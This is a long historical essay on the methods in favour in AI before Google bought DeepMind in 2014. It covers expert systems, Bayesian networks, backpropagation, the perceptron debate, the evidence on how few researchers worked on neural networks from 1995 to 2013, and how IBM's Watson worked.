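# Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind and the approaches to AI that were then in favour

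## The main approaches to AI before 2012

In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London start-up with no revenue whose stated goal was to build a general artificial intelligence. DeepMind was trying to do this by combining neural networks with reinforcement learning. Neural networks are programs made of layers of simple units joined by links of adjustable strength, and reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a reward signal. For most of the two decades before the sale, researchers at the leading machine learning and computer vision conferences had favoured other methods over neural networks.

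AI took its name from a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, and its researchers have disagreed ever since about where a program's competence should come from. In symbolic AI, people write that competence into the program as rules, logic and stored facts. In statistical machine learning, a program fits a mathematical model to data. Statistical methods include Bayesian networks and support vector machines. A support vector machine separates two classes of examples with the boundary that has the widest margin. Neural networks also learn from data, but their designers specify much less in advance about what the program should look for.

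### Symbolic AI and expert systems

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon did most to establish the premise of symbolic AI, that thinking consists of operations on symbols and a digital computer can therefore do it. Early programs worked in well-defined artificial settings such as checkers, geometry proofs and simulated rooms with a few objects. In the 1970s researchers moved on to narrow real-world fields and wrote expert systems, programs that hold a specialist's working knowledge as a long list of if-then rules.

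The standard example is MYCIN, which a group at Stanford built in the 1970s to help doctors identify bacterial infections and choose antibiotics. One of its rules, put into English, amounts to this:

> If the organism is Gram-negative, and it is rod-shaped, and it is anaerobic, then there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is *Bacteroides*.

A separate part of MYCIN applies the rules. It starts from a goal, such as identifying the organism, finds the rules whose conclusions bear on that goal, and checks their conditions by using further rules or prompting the doctor for a laboratory result. Each rule's conclusion has a certainty factor, such as 0.6. *Details of the Consultation System* explains that these factors range from −1 to +1 so that evidence can count against a conclusion as well as for it. If one rule supports an organism at 0.6 and another supports it at 0.4, the second raises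 the certainty by four tenths of the remaining distance to 1, giving 0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.76.

A doctor who doubts one of MYCIN's conclusions can read the rules that produced it, which is an advantage in medicine. But somebody has to get every rule from an expert and put it into the program. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford coined the term "knowledge engineering" for this job, and it came into general use only around 1975, according to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*. The certainty factors were also a weakness, because they relied on experts' estimates and on a combining formula that was not guaranteed to behave as probabilities should.

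### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram that represents uncertainty with probabilities. Each node stands for something that may or may not be true, and arrows usually run from causes to effects. Each node has a table giving its probability for every combination of its direct causes.

In a simplified example, rain falls on 20% of nights, a sprinkler runs on 10% regardless of the weather, and the grass is wet in the morning if either has happened and dry otherwise. Out of 100 nights, 2 have both rain and the sprinkler, 18 have only rain, 8 have only the sprinkler and 72 have neither. If the grass is wet, 28 nights are possible, 20 of them rainy, so the probability of rain rises from 0.20 to 20/28, or about 0.71. If a neighbour then mentions that the sprinkler was on, only 10 nights fit both facts, 2 of them rainy, and the probability of rain drops back to 0.20.

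It is hard to write a list of rules that lowers confidence in one explanation when evidence for another appears. A rule that concludes rain from wet grass with strength 0.7 applies whenever the grass is wet, and learning that the sprinkler was on does not weaken the conclusion unless a programmer anticipated that case. A Bayesian network makes the correction automatically because its structure represents rain and the sprinkler as two possible causes of wet grass.

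The diagram also greatly reduces the number of probabilities needed. A complete table for 30 yes-or-no facts has over a billion entries (2³⁰ − 1), but a network in which no fact has more than three direct causes needs at most 240 numbers.

### Neural networks and backpropagation

Each unit in a neural network multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. The units sit in layers, and the output of one layer is the input of the next. Learning means finding weights that produce the desired behaviour. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (Schmidhuber, 2014), a long survey of the field, uses a common measure of error, which is half the square of the difference between the network's output and the right answer.

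Backpropagation works out how much each weight contributed to that error. A network with one input, one "hidden" unit in the middle and one output unit is enough to show how. Each unit passes on its sum if the sum is positive, and zero otherwise. The input is 2 and the weight into the hidden unit is 0.5, so the hidden unit puts out 1. The weight between the hidden unit and the output is 0.8, so the network's answer is 0.8. The right answer is 1, so the error is ½ × (0.8 − 1)² = 0.02.

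The program then works backwards from the error. The error changes with the output at a rate of 0.8 − 1 = −0.2. The output changes with the hidden unit's value at a rate of 0.8, the weight between them, and the hidden unit's value changes with the input weight at a rate of 2, the input itself. Multiplying the three rates gives −0.2 × 0.8 × 2 = −0.32, so a small increase in the input weight would reduce the error. With a step size of 0.1, the program raises the input weight to 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.32 = 0.532. The same method raises the output weight from 0.8 to 0.82. With the new weights, the network's output is about 0.872 and the error falls to 0.008.

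Training repeats this over many examples, for every weight at once. The chain of multiplications also caused a problem that troubled the method for years. Networks of the 1980s commonly used a smooth S-shaped function whose slope is never more than a quarter, and the product includes that slope once for each layer. With weights of about 1, a correction shrinks to roughly a millionth of its size after passing back through ten layers, so the early layers hardly learn.

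### Reinforcement learning and artificial general intelligence

In reinforcement learning, unlike in the example above, nobody supplies the right answer. The program acts, its actions change what happens to it next, and from time to time it receives a number, called the reward. Its task is to find behaviour that makes the total reward as high as possible. A program learning a video game might have only the score to go on. A loss on the sixtieth move may result from a mistake on the twelfth, and the reward does not identify which move was responsible. Marvin Minsky, one of AI's founders, wrote about this in 1963 as the problem of credit assignment. Reinforcement learning is a kind of problem, and a neural network is one of several kinds of system that can be trained to solve it.

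Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks that people do, unlike a program that only plays chess or diagnoses blood infections. The founders of the field had a similar goal, but by the 1990s it was rare. In 1991 the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks complained that researchers had retreated into specialised subproblems. "Nobody talks about replicating the full gamut of human intelligence any more," he wrote. The historian Thomas Haigh quotes him in *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM. DeepMind made AGI its declared goal about twenty years after Brooks's complaint.

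### The perceptron and the 1969 book

Neural networks are as old as AI. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, worked out the theory of a learning machine in the late 1950s with money from the US Navy. In *The Perceptron*, Rosenblatt (1958) took what he called the "connectionist" position on memory, that the brain may never record images of what it has seen and instead retains information as new connections between cells. The machine that followed, the Mark I Perceptron, had a 400-pixel camera, 512 adjustable weights and eight outputs.

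People trained Rosenblatt's perceptron by correcting it. Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* describes film from the mid-1960s in which a researcher projects slides of faces and works two switches, one marked for man or woman and the other for wrong or right. The machine mistook George Harrison of the Beatles for a woman because of his hair, and the researcher marked it wrong. This training is hard to reconcile with the publicity in a laboratory bulletin from the summer of 1958, in which Rosenblatt (1958) announced a machine that would identify its surroundings "without any human training or control".

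Rosenblatt's main critics were Minsky and Seymour Papert, both at MIT. A perceptron adds up weighted evidence and outputs yes if the total passes a threshold. Minsky and Papert objected on mathematical grounds that a perceptron with a single layer of weights cannot answer some simple questions, whatever those weights are. One example is "exclusive or", or XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. To output no when both inputs are off, the perceptron needs a threshold of zero or more. To output yes when either input is on alone, it needs each weight to exceed the threshold. The two weights together then exceed the threshold as well, so the perceptron wrongly outputs yes when both inputs are on.

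Minsky and Papert (1969) studied machines that add up scores from many small tests, each covering only one patch of an image, and compare the total with a threshold. They proved in *Perceptrons* that no such machine can tell whether a figure is in one piece. A long figure in two pieces can be drawn so that a change at its left end would join them, as would a change at its right end, but both changes together would leave it in two pieces. If the threshold is zero and the original figure scores −1, each change must add more than 1, say 2. No test is wide enough to cover both ends, so the effects add up and the figure with both changes scores +3. The machine therefore wrongly classes it as being in one piece.

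Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* also described tasks that the perceptron could do. A figure is convex unless some point outside it lies on a straight line between two points inside it, so a perceptron can recognise convex figures using tests that each look at only three points. Minsky and Papert complained that enthusiasts seldom asked which tasks suited the machine. They also worried that, as pictures got bigger, the weights could grow impractically large and learning impractically slow.

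Adding another layer of weights solves the XOR problem, but in 1969 there was no generally accepted way to train the resulting network. Minsky and Papert gave an "intuitive judgement", without proof, that extending perceptrons to more layers would be sterile, and called confirming or rejecting this an important research problem.

How much harm the book did is still in dispute. Minsky took credit for a good deal of it, telling the writer Jeremy Bernstein in 1981 that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons and that "our book put a stop to those". The dates do not support this very well. For *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, Olazaran (1991) interviewed many of the people involved and found that the field was already in crisis by the mid-1960s. Of the three main American groups, Bernard Widrow's had begun applying its methods to antennas and signal filtering, and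 the one at the Stanford Research Institute had lost its funding in 1966 and switched to robots based on symbolic AI. Rosenblatt carried on but could not raise money for a large machine. He also knew the weaknesses of perceptrons, and in 1962 had published a list of fifteen open problems, including how to train more than one layer.

Even so, the critics may share some of the blame, because Minsky had been making the same arguments in public since the late 1950s, and Olazaran thinks those arguments had much of their effect before the book appeared. Funding mattered as well. *Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018), citing an earlier historian, reports that a few symbolic groups at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford received 75% of what the Air Force and ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent on AI between 1964 and 1974. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied to the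 book in 1970, protesting that no enthusiast regarded the single-layer machine as typical. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident the next year, at 43.

Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, admitted to "some hostility" and to wanting to stop money going to misleading applications, but denied having tried to kill the field. He wrote that more than half of the book reported things perceptrons could do, and that AI researchers took a study of limits as a condemnation of the whole approach because they habitually looked for one universal mechanism. This is partly self-defence, but his account of how people read the book fits what Olazaran found. Readers took theorems about one-layer networks to apply to networks of any depth. Most likely, the decline was well under way when the book appeared, and the book then made it much harder to reverse. Bottou (2017), a neural-network researcher, argues in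 his *Foreword* to the 2017 reissue that the book's part in the decline is the wrong question, and would rather know what Minsky and Papert had understood that neural-network researchers of the 1960s and 1980s had missed.

### The expert-systems boom and collapse

After the perceptron fell out of favour, symbolic AI faced little competition. Cardon and colleagues counted citations to papers on each approach and found that symbolic AI led from the mid-1960s to the early 1990s. Historians disagree about how steadily the field grew. Technology's Stories (2018) divides American AI between 1956 and 1996 into two booms, each followed by a bust. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh argues that the supposed winter of the 1970s never happened and that the decade was one of steady growth for researchers, despite the sceptics.

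The second bust is undisputed. It followed a boom in the 1980s, when expert systems brought AI out of the laboratory and into business with heavy public funding. Some start-ups sold expert-system software, and others, including Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., sold computers designed to run Lisp, the programming language that AI researchers favoured. In *If It Works, It's Not AI*, Phillips (1999) used these firms as case studies in how to bring AI to market and, often, how to fail.

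Sales slumped towards the end of the 1980s and investors stopped funding new companies. Attendance at the main AI conferences had peaked in 1986 and fell until about 1999. Companies went on automating decisions with encoded rules, but they called it business logic, and careful managers left the term "artificial intelligence" off budget requests. Universities changed more slowly, but grants became harder to get, which affected students and junior researchers.

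### The turn to probability

Knowledge engineering sold badly, but its deeper problem was how much knowledge its programs needed. Language is the clearest example. "Time flies like an arrow" and "fruit flies like a banana" look alike, but "flies" is a verb in the first and a noun in the second, and a reader can tell only by knowing that there are fruit flies but no time flies. In the 1970s most AI researchers concluded that a language program would need a vast store of such knowledge, but attempts to write it all down failed.

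A speech-recognition group at IBM under Fred Jelinek estimated from a large body of text how likely each word was to follow another, and used those probabilities to interpret ambiguous sounds. Much of the text came from 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while fighting an antitrust case. By 1984 the system could transcribe speech from a vocabulary of five thousand words, though a mainframe took all night to process one sentence. Jelinek joked that the system improved whenever he fired a linguist. By about 1992 statistical methods had replaced hand-written rules in mainstream work on parsing sentences.

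Within AI, the change came through Judea Pearl of the University of California, Los Angeles, who developed Bayesian networks in the 1980s and set them out in *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988). The computer scientist Stuart Russell has compared this achievement to George Boole's in logic, and recalls that leading researchers from both the logical and neural-network camps took up probability within a few years. Russell had a stake in the outcome, since *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the textbook he and Peter Norvig published in 1995, gave probability special attention. The book soon became the standard undergraduate text around the world.

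Pearl and the IBM group were both interested in probability but had little else in common. Pearl wanted human experts to specify the relationships, so that people could justify a system's conclusion by pointing to the links behind it. The IBM group estimated its numbers from data, and no number corresponded to a particular piece of knowledge. In that respect they were more like the weights of a neural network.

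### The return of neural networks

The missing training method reached a wide audience in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published "Learning representations by back-propagating errors" in *Nature*. They were not the first to have the idea, and Schmidhuber traces the method to the 1960s and 1970s and its use on neural networks to 1981. The *Nature* paper showed people who had dismissed neural networks that the method worked.

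*Parallel Distributed Processing*, the book that made the case for the revived approach that year, included a small network that learned XOR, a task no single-layer network can learn. Papert was unimpressed, and pointed out that the network had needed 2,232 repetitions to learn only four cases. He thought it was reasonable to be surprised either that it had learned at all or that it had learned so slowly. His scepticism about larger problems had some basis. By the end of the 1980s researchers were finding that networks with many layers trained badly, as the shrinking corrections described above would suggest.

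Shallower networks did have practical uses. At Bell Labs, a team under Yann LeCun trained them on many examples of handwritten ZIP codes from the US Postal Service, instead of writing rules for every way of drawing an 8. LeCun's convolutional networks apply the same small set of weights across the whole image, so they can recognise a stroke learned in one corner when it appears in another. Yoshua Bengio, then a postdoctoral researcher, helped to extend the work to bank cheques, and from 1996 NCR built it into commercial cheque-reading machines.

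Most work on neural networks happened away from the old centres of AI. Russell and Norvig gave the subject one of the 27 chapters in their 1995 textbook, and interest soon fell again elsewhere, but a few groups kept working on it. Hinton had left Carnegie Mellon for the University of Toronto, partly because he objected to American computer scientists working on the Reagan administration's "Star Wars" missile defence. LeCun later moved from Bell Labs to New York University, and Bengio set up in Montreal. Jürgen Schmidhuber, in Lugano, Switzerland, worked on recurrent networks, which feed their own earlier activity back in as input. In 1995 he and Sepp Hochreiter described one with a memory cell that let error corrections pass backwards over many steps without fading.

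## How small a minority neural-network researchers were, 1995 to 2013

Several researchers who kept working on neural networks after the mid-1990s have since described being shut out of their own field until about 2012. Nobody counted machine-learning researchers by method, so the evidence on how few worked on neural networks is indirect. It consists mainly of conference decisions, citation counts, one survey of experts and the contents of textbooks, and these do not all support the same conclusion.

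### Title words at NIPS

The best-known evidence concerns the Neural Information Processing Systems conference (NIPS), which started in 1987 and became one of the two main machine-learning conferences. In *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (2003), the Microsoft researchers Simard, Steinkraus and Platt wrote that neural networks had been extremely popular in the early 1990s but had since fallen out of favour. They added that in 2000 the NIPS organisers had pointed out that using the term "neural networks" in a submission's title correlated negatively with acceptance. Naming support vector machines, Bayesian networks or variational methods, which approximate probabilities that would take too long to compute exactly, correlated positively.

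Simard and colleagues were repeating the organisers' remark that having "neural networks" in a paper's title correlated negatively with acceptance, and they gave no figures. Even with figures, the correlation would show only a difference in acceptance rates, not how many such papers were submitted. If a conference accepts 30% of all papers and 15% of those with "neural networks" in the title, the correlation is negative whether 20 such papers were submitted or 200. An author can also change a title without changing the method. ML Anthology's *NeurIPS 2000* lists the papers accepted that year, including "A Neural Probabilistic Language Model" by Bengio and two colleagues, about a network that learns to predict the next word of a text. The list leaves out rejected papers, so nobody can use it to check the correlation.

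Platt was not an obvious partisan of neural networks, since he had devised a fast and widely used way of training support vector machines. But the three were arguing for neural networks, and they tested theirs on MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits with 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Their best convolutional network misread 0.4% of the test digits, or about 40, which was the best result they knew of. The best support vector machine in their comparison misread 0.6%.

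Most of that lead came from extra training images. Simard and colleagues made many new examples from each digit by moving its pixels by small, smooth, random amounts, imitating the wobble of a writer's hand. With only simpler distortions such as shifts and rotations, the kind used for the support vector machine, their network also misread 0.6%. A reader in 2003 could fairly conclude that neural networks read digits as well as the fashionable method, and perhaps a little better with some ingenuity, which was hardly a reason to switch. Simard and colleagues thought neural-network research had slowed because people believed that training a network took "arcane black magic".

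### The objection about convexity

Reviewers also had a theoretical reason to prefer support vector machines to neural networks. Training either one means searching for the numbers that make its error smallest. The error of a support vector machine is convex, meaning it is shaped like a single bowl, so a program that keeps moving downhill will provably approach the lowest point. The error of a neural network can have many separate valleys, and training may settle in one that is not the lowest.

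XOR, the function that a single-layer perceptron cannot compute, gives a short proof that a network with hidden units can have an error surface that is not bowl-shaped. A network with two hidden units can compute XOR with some setting of its weights, even if the inputs reach the output only through those units. Swapping the two units, along with all their weights, leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, so there is a second, equally good setting. If the error surface were a bowl, the point halfway between these settings would be just as good. But at that point the hidden units have identical weights and act as a single unit, and a network with one hidden unit cannot compute XOR.

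A French researcher interviewed anonymously by Cardon and colleagues recalled that for years almost the only objection reviewers raised was that training neural networks is a non-convex problem. LeCun said the field had an epidemic of "convexitis". After NIPS rejected the neural-network group's papers in 2007, its members held their own meeting at a Vancouver hotel and arranged transport from the conference. LeCun's talk there was titled "Who Is Afraid of Non-convex Loss Functions?" He has since argued that when a method keeps working in experiments without a theoretical guarantee, the theory should change.

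The sceptics also had a practical point. A computer vision researcher told Cardon and colleagues that when LeCun was a guest professor at the researcher's laboratory, nobody wanted to have lunch with him. LeCun would report that his ten-layer network did as well as the other methods, and his hosts would ask what was new about that. He answered that there was not enough data. The hosts' question was fair at the time. Support vector machines did very well on the small datasets most people had, so a network that only matched them and was much harder to train had little to offer. The researcher also said that only five laboratories in the world could get such networks to work. These memories date from 2018, after neural networks had won, and the researcher may have understated the number of laboratories.

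In slides for a talk in March 2009, LeCun (2009) called the kernel machine the most common architecture in machine learning. Kernel machines, of which support vector machines are the best-known kind, make predictions about a new example from its similarity to stored ones. LeCun complained that they usually worked on hand-designed features, measurements of an image or sound that an expert had chosen in advance, so that only the last step involved any learning. *NIPS 2010* (2010), a tongue-in-cheek blog post about getting papers accepted, lists words that went with acceptance that year, beginning with "subgradient", "polyhedral" and "treewidth". The first two are terms from optimisation, and the third measures how tangled a network diagram is, which matters for computing probabilities with it. The favoured vocabulary had changed little in the ten years since the organisers' remark.

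### Submissions to ICML

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), the other main meeting, published its 2010 decisions on papers, grouped by the main topic that authors chose. The table gives some of the topics, with a total added up from the full list.

| Main topic | Submitted | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep architectures | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| Neural networks | 8 | 1 | 13% |
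| Kernel methods | 26 | 6 | 23% |
| Bayesian inference | 16 | 7 | 44% |
| Probabilistic models | 28 | 6 | 21% |
| Reinforcement learning | 49 | 16 | 33% |
| All topics | 593 | 152 | 26% |

"Deep architectures" in practice meant neural networks with many layers. Together the two neural topics drew 18 papers, or 3% of submissions. Authors could also name secondary topics, and counting those, between 36 and 53 papers involved neural networks, or 6 to 9% of submissions. The range is wide because some papers may have named both topics. Reinforcement learning, which DeepMind was about to combine with neural networks, was the largest single topic at the conference.

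Neural-network researchers were few at ICML in 2010, but the reviewers were not especially hard on them, accepting 7 of their 18 papers, a better rate than the average. Only one of the eight papers under the old label was accepted, compared with six of the ten under the new one, "deep architectures". These numbers are too small to show that the stigma of 2000 was still at work. If every paper had a 26% chance, a group of eight would have one success or none more than a third of the time. The result for deep architectures is harder to put down to luck, since ten such papers would do that well only about 2% of the time, although one or two flukes of this kind are to be expected in a list of some sixty topics.

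In 2011 Richard Socher, then a doctoral student at Stanford working on neural networks, noticed that people were again using the "once disreputable" word "neural" where they had been writing "deep learning". He was writing in *Interesting Neural Network Papers at ICML 2011*, a guest post on the blog of the machine-learning researcher John Langford. The conference had four sessions on neural networks that year, and Socher thought they were making a comeback. In 2012 ICML accepted 13 of the 29 papers (45%) in its combined category for neural networks and deep learning, compared with 27% of papers overall. All this came before the ImageNet contest of October 2012, in which a neural network beat the established methods of image recognition by a wide margin.

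The group also had its own meetings. LeCun ran an annual workshop on learning at Snowbird, a ski resort in Utah, from 1986 to 2012, and then started the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) with Bengio. According to KDnuggets' *The ICLR Experiment* (2016), deep learning was already gaining acceptance at NIPS and ICML but had no conference of its own, and the founders also wanted to try a more open way of reviewing papers. ICLR's founding is therefore weak evidence that these researchers were excluded from other conferences, and may be better evidence that there were now enough of them to fill one.

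### LeCun's letter to the vision conference

Computer vision researchers were less receptive to neural networks. Early in 2012 LeCun wrote to an organiser of CVPR, the field's leading conference, to withdraw a paper after seeing its reviews, and the letter soon circulated online. The paper described a system that labels every pixel of a photograph as sky, road, building and so on. LeCun wrote that the system beat all published results on three standard datasets and ran about ten times as fast as its competitors. It learned all its features from data, and he was astonished that the reviewers had counted this against it. He thought they were either ignorant of his kind of method or hostile to it. He wrote that he would send the paper to ICML instead and stop submitting to vision conferences.

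ICML published the paper in 2012 as *Scene Parsing with Multiscale Feature Learning, Purity Trees, and Optimal Covers*, by Farabet, Couprie and colleagues, with LeCun as the last author. Their program labels a 320-by-240-pixel image in under a second.

People on the other side of the argument agree with the letter's general picture. Their agreement matters because an angry author is not the best judge of his reviewers, and many good papers are rejected by one conference and accepted by the next. Yuille and Liu (2018), two vision researchers, wrote in *Deep Nets* that their community was "fairly skeptical" until the ImageNet result, and that papers on neural networks had sometimes been hard to publish. They are not enthusiasts, and much of their article is about what neural networks still do badly. The vision researcher whom Cardon and colleagues interviewed also remembered CVPR rejecting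 LeCun's papers in earlier years.

Vision researchers had more to lose than most because many had spent years designing features by hand, and a system that learned its own features would make that work unnecessary if it succeeded. It was also hard to explain why such a system worked. In the interviews, the objection that comes up after convexity is that a vision researcher should understand and be able to defend each step of a program.

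### Counting citations

Cardon and colleagues also tried to measure the standing of neural networks across science, and the result seems to flatly contradict their interviews. In February 2018 they searched Web of Science, a large database of scientific papers, with two lists of keywords. The symbolic list, which included "expert system", "knowledge representation", "theorem prover", "minimax" and the programming languages Lisp and Prolog, matched 65,522 papers. The list for connectionism, an older name for the neural-network approach, included "artificial neural network", "perceptron", "deep learning" and the names of particular network designs, and matched 106,278. They then compared the number of cited publications in each body of work, period by period from 1935 to 2005, after adjusting for the size of the database.

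Connectionist work was clearly ahead from the mid-1990s. Yet the same article describes 1995 to 2007 as years when neural-network researchers had almost no institutional support and conferences rejected their papers.

Both can be true because the comparison covers only neural networks and symbolic AI. Neither list contains "support vector machine", "kernel", "Bayesian network" or "hidden Markov model", so the comparison leaves out the methods that displaced neural networks at NIPS. At ICML in 2010, the topics closest to symbolic AI, on learning with logic programs and with stored knowledge, drew 5 papers, neural networks and deep architectures drew 18, and six topics on kernel and probabilistic methods drew 103. A count without those six topics would put neural networks well ahead, although they made up only 3% of the submissions.

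The chart begins in 1935, before there were any perceptrons or expert systems, so it seems to date each citation by the cited work rather than the citing paper. If so, the totals for neural-network papers of the 1990s count every citation they received up to early 2018, including those from the deep learning boom after 2012, and part of their lead over symbolic AI reflects a reputation they acquired later. The database also covers every science, so an engineer who used a small network to forecast river levels would count as a connectionist even if they had never sent a paper to NIPS.

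That last feature is a flaw in a study of AI researchers, but it helps in judging the claim that neural-network researchers were a minority. Outside computer science, neural networks were an ordinary tool for fitting curves to data, and many people kept using them while machine-learning theorists turned to other methods.

The chart is more reliable on the decline of symbolic AI, which evidence from the conferences also supports. Thomas Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that by the 2010s NIPS was much larger than the annual meeting of the American AI association, where symbolic methods had long dominated. In 2011 Michael Wooldridge, who was chairing the main European AI conference, invited machine-learning specialists to join its programme committee, but few were interested. Neural-network researchers were thus a small group within machine learning, which had itself largely separated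 from the field called AI.

### What AI experts expected to work

For their report *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked AI experts in 2012 and 2013 which research approaches might contribute most to "high-level machine intelligence", roughly a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. They invited 549 people from four groups, and 170 (31%) replied, according to the results page of PT-AI, Müller's conference series on the philosophy and theory of AI. Attendees of two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence supplied 72 of the replies, and participants in one of Müller's conferences supplied 43. Another 29 came from people on a list of the hundred most cited authors in AI, and 26 from members of the Greek AI association, only one in ten of whom replied.

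Respondents could choose any number of 17 options. Cognitive science was the most popular, chosen by 47.9%, followed by integrated cognitive architectures (designs that combine memory, perception and reasoning in one system) and algorithms revealed by computational neuroscience, with 42.0% each. Artificial neural networks were fourth, at 39.6%. Large-scale datasets were chosen by 35.5%, logic-based systems by 21.3% and Bayesian nets by 2.6%.

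Four in ten respondents chose neural networks, nearly twice the share that chose logic, so the approach was far from disreputable among them. But choosing it meant only that it might help. The shares add up to about 470%, so the average respondent chose between four and five options. The sample also leaned towards people with a special interest in human-level AI, who were a small and unusual part of the profession. Some of them replied after the ImageNet contest, which may have raised support for neural networks.

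The survey, like the citation study, is a poor comparison of neural networks with their real competitors. Neither support vector machines nor machine learning was on the list. According to PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, one anonymous respondent objected and wanted a box for machine learning instead of one for neural networks. Bayesian nets were on the list, but their 2.6% share is suspicious because it does not match a whole number of people out of either 169 or 170, while every other share matches a whole number out of 169. The figure may be a misprint or may come from only some of the respondents, so it is not good evidence that experts thought fifteen times better of neural networks than of Bayesian methods.

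### Textbooks and the Canadian money

Haigh found that AI textbooks of the 1980s had dropped neural networks completely. By the mid-1990s neural networks were back, with a chapter in Russell and Norvig. Textbooks usually lag some years behind teachers' views of what every student should know. Haigh, then a student at Manchester, profiled its AI group in 1994. Two of the group's seven members worked on neural networks, and its professor, David Brée, named neural networks as the most recent of perhaps three "islands of success" in AI. They were part of the ordinary second-year course for students who started a year after Haigh.

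Neural networks lost ground in teaching during these years, though they did not disappear. The third edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook (2010) had a single section on them, in a general chapter on learning from examples, near a section on support vector machines. Christopher Bishop's *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning* (2006), a standard graduate text, had one chapter on them, followed by two on kernel methods. A student at the time would have learned about neural networks as an established but somewhat dated technique, and probably would not have chosen them for a thesis.

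The minority looks smallest when measured by its funding. Cardon and colleagues write that the group around Hinton, LeCun and Bengio had only one backer, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which pays for researchers at different universities to meet and work together. Hinton led its programme on neural computation from 2004. CIFAR gave the three a way to keep in touch, bring in students and plan what the journalist John Markoff called a conspiracy to win back the field.

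Neural networks in general cannot have had "only one backer". Simard's group was working on them at Microsoft, which had a commercial interest in reading faxes and handwriting on tablet computers, and Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland was not part of the Canadian programme. The number of funders is also a poor guide to the number of researchers. But CIFAR's role explains why the usual history features the people it does, since the researchers CIFAR brought together later wrote much of it.

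### The quarrel over credit

Schmidhuber has objected to that story more persistently than anyone. In 2015 LeCun, Bengio and Hinton published a survey of deep learning in *Nature*, and he responded with *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy"*, a title that mocks the group's half-joking name for itself. He accused the three, who were collaborators with CIFAR funding, of citing one another heavily and leaving out people who had the ideas first. He also wrote that the term "deep learning" was older than they implied. Rina Dechter had introduced it to machine learning in 1986, and Igor Aizenberg and colleagues had applied it to neural networks in 2000.

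Schmidhuber's most substantial complaint is about 2006, when Hinton's group is usually said to have revived deep networks. The group trained a network in two stages. The layers first learned to capture patterns in the data without being given right answers, and backpropagation then adjusted the whole network for the task. The first stage gave the early layers a useful starting point, so it mattered less that the corrections reaching them were faint. Schmidhuber replied that he had done something very similar in the early 1990s with a stack of recurrent networks he called a neural history compressor. The lowest network learns to predict its next input, and each one above it learns a compressed version of the information in the network below.

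Schmidhuber was defending his own priority, and a similar idea in a different kind of network is not the same invention. But Yuille and Liu, who were writing about the field in general and had less at stake, support his main point. They judged that researchers had worked out almost all the basic ideas behind today's successful networks in the 1980s and 1990s, and that the later additions were large datasets and powerful computers. The phrase "few lone pioneers" therefore leaves out other researchers, including some in Lugano and at Microsoft. Including them does not make the field large, however, and most of the earlier work that Schmidhuber wanted credited doesn't show how many people were working on neural networks in, say, 2005.

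The claim that neural-network researchers were a small minority holds best for computer vision, where neural networks were rare and unwelcome up to 2012. It is also well supported for NIPS from about 2000 to 2007, though the evidence is more recollections than counts. At ICML, neural-network papers were still only a few per cent of submissions in 2010, but by then they were doing better than average with reviewers. The claim does not hold for science at large, where neural networks had overtaken symbolic AI and many people used them without considering it unorthodox. It also does not hold for the mixed group of AI experts Müller and Bostrom surveyed.

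## IBM's Watson and AI built on stored knowledge, 2011 to 2014

IBM's Watson was the best-known AI system in the years before Google bought DeepMind, and it made almost no use of neural networks. In February 2011 it beat the two most successful champions of *Jeopardy!*, an American television quiz show. Watson took its answers from a large store of text and databases. Over the next three years IBM, Google and the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen all invested in similar systems, which store knowledge in a form people can read, separate from the program that uses it.

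A *Jeopardy!* clue is a statement, and contestants respond with the question it answers. The first of three contestants to press a buzzer responds. A correct response wins the clue's value and a wrong one loses the same amount. Contestants have about three seconds to find an answer and judge whether it is worth the risk. IBM chose the game as its next challenge after the chess computer Deep Blue, and also because businesses had large amounts of text that ordinary software could not use.

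The IBM team decided that Watson should work mainly from existing text, rather than follow the obvious plan of building a database of the things quiz shows ask about. Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010) explain why in *Building Watson*. In a sample of 20,000 clues they found 2,500 different types of answer, such as "maneuver", "country" or "singer", and the 200 most common types covered less than half of the clues.

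### How Watson answered a clue

One of the team's examples is the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974". The answer is Richard Nixon, whom Gerald Ford pardoned.

Watson first analysed the clue's grammar. It looked for the words that the answer would replace, here "He", and for any word giving the type of answer. This clue has only a pronoun, as do many of the roughly 12% of clues that state no type. Watson also broke some clues into parts. To solve one about the most northerly of the four countries with which the United States had no diplomatic relations, it had to list the four (then Bhutan, Cuba, Iran and North Korea) before comparing their positions.

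Watson then ran several searches over its encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and literary works, and over a few databases. These searches were meant to miss as little as possible, because Watson could only give an answer that they had found. It took candidate answers from document titles and from names in the passages it found. For about 85% of clues, the correct answer was among the top 250 candidates. A quick scoring step then cut several hundred candidates to about a hundred.

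Watson searched again for each surviving candidate, adding the candidate to the words of the clue. The search for Nixon found the passage "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974". More than 50 programs, called scorers, then rated how well the evidence supported each candidate. One counted the words that the passage shared with the clue, giving rare words more weight. Another measured the longest stretch of the passage that was similar to the clue, such as the date. Ford and Nixon scored equally with these two scorers because the sentence contains both names. A third compared grammatical structure. The clue was about the person who was pardoned, and in the passage that is Nixon, so Ford scored much lower.

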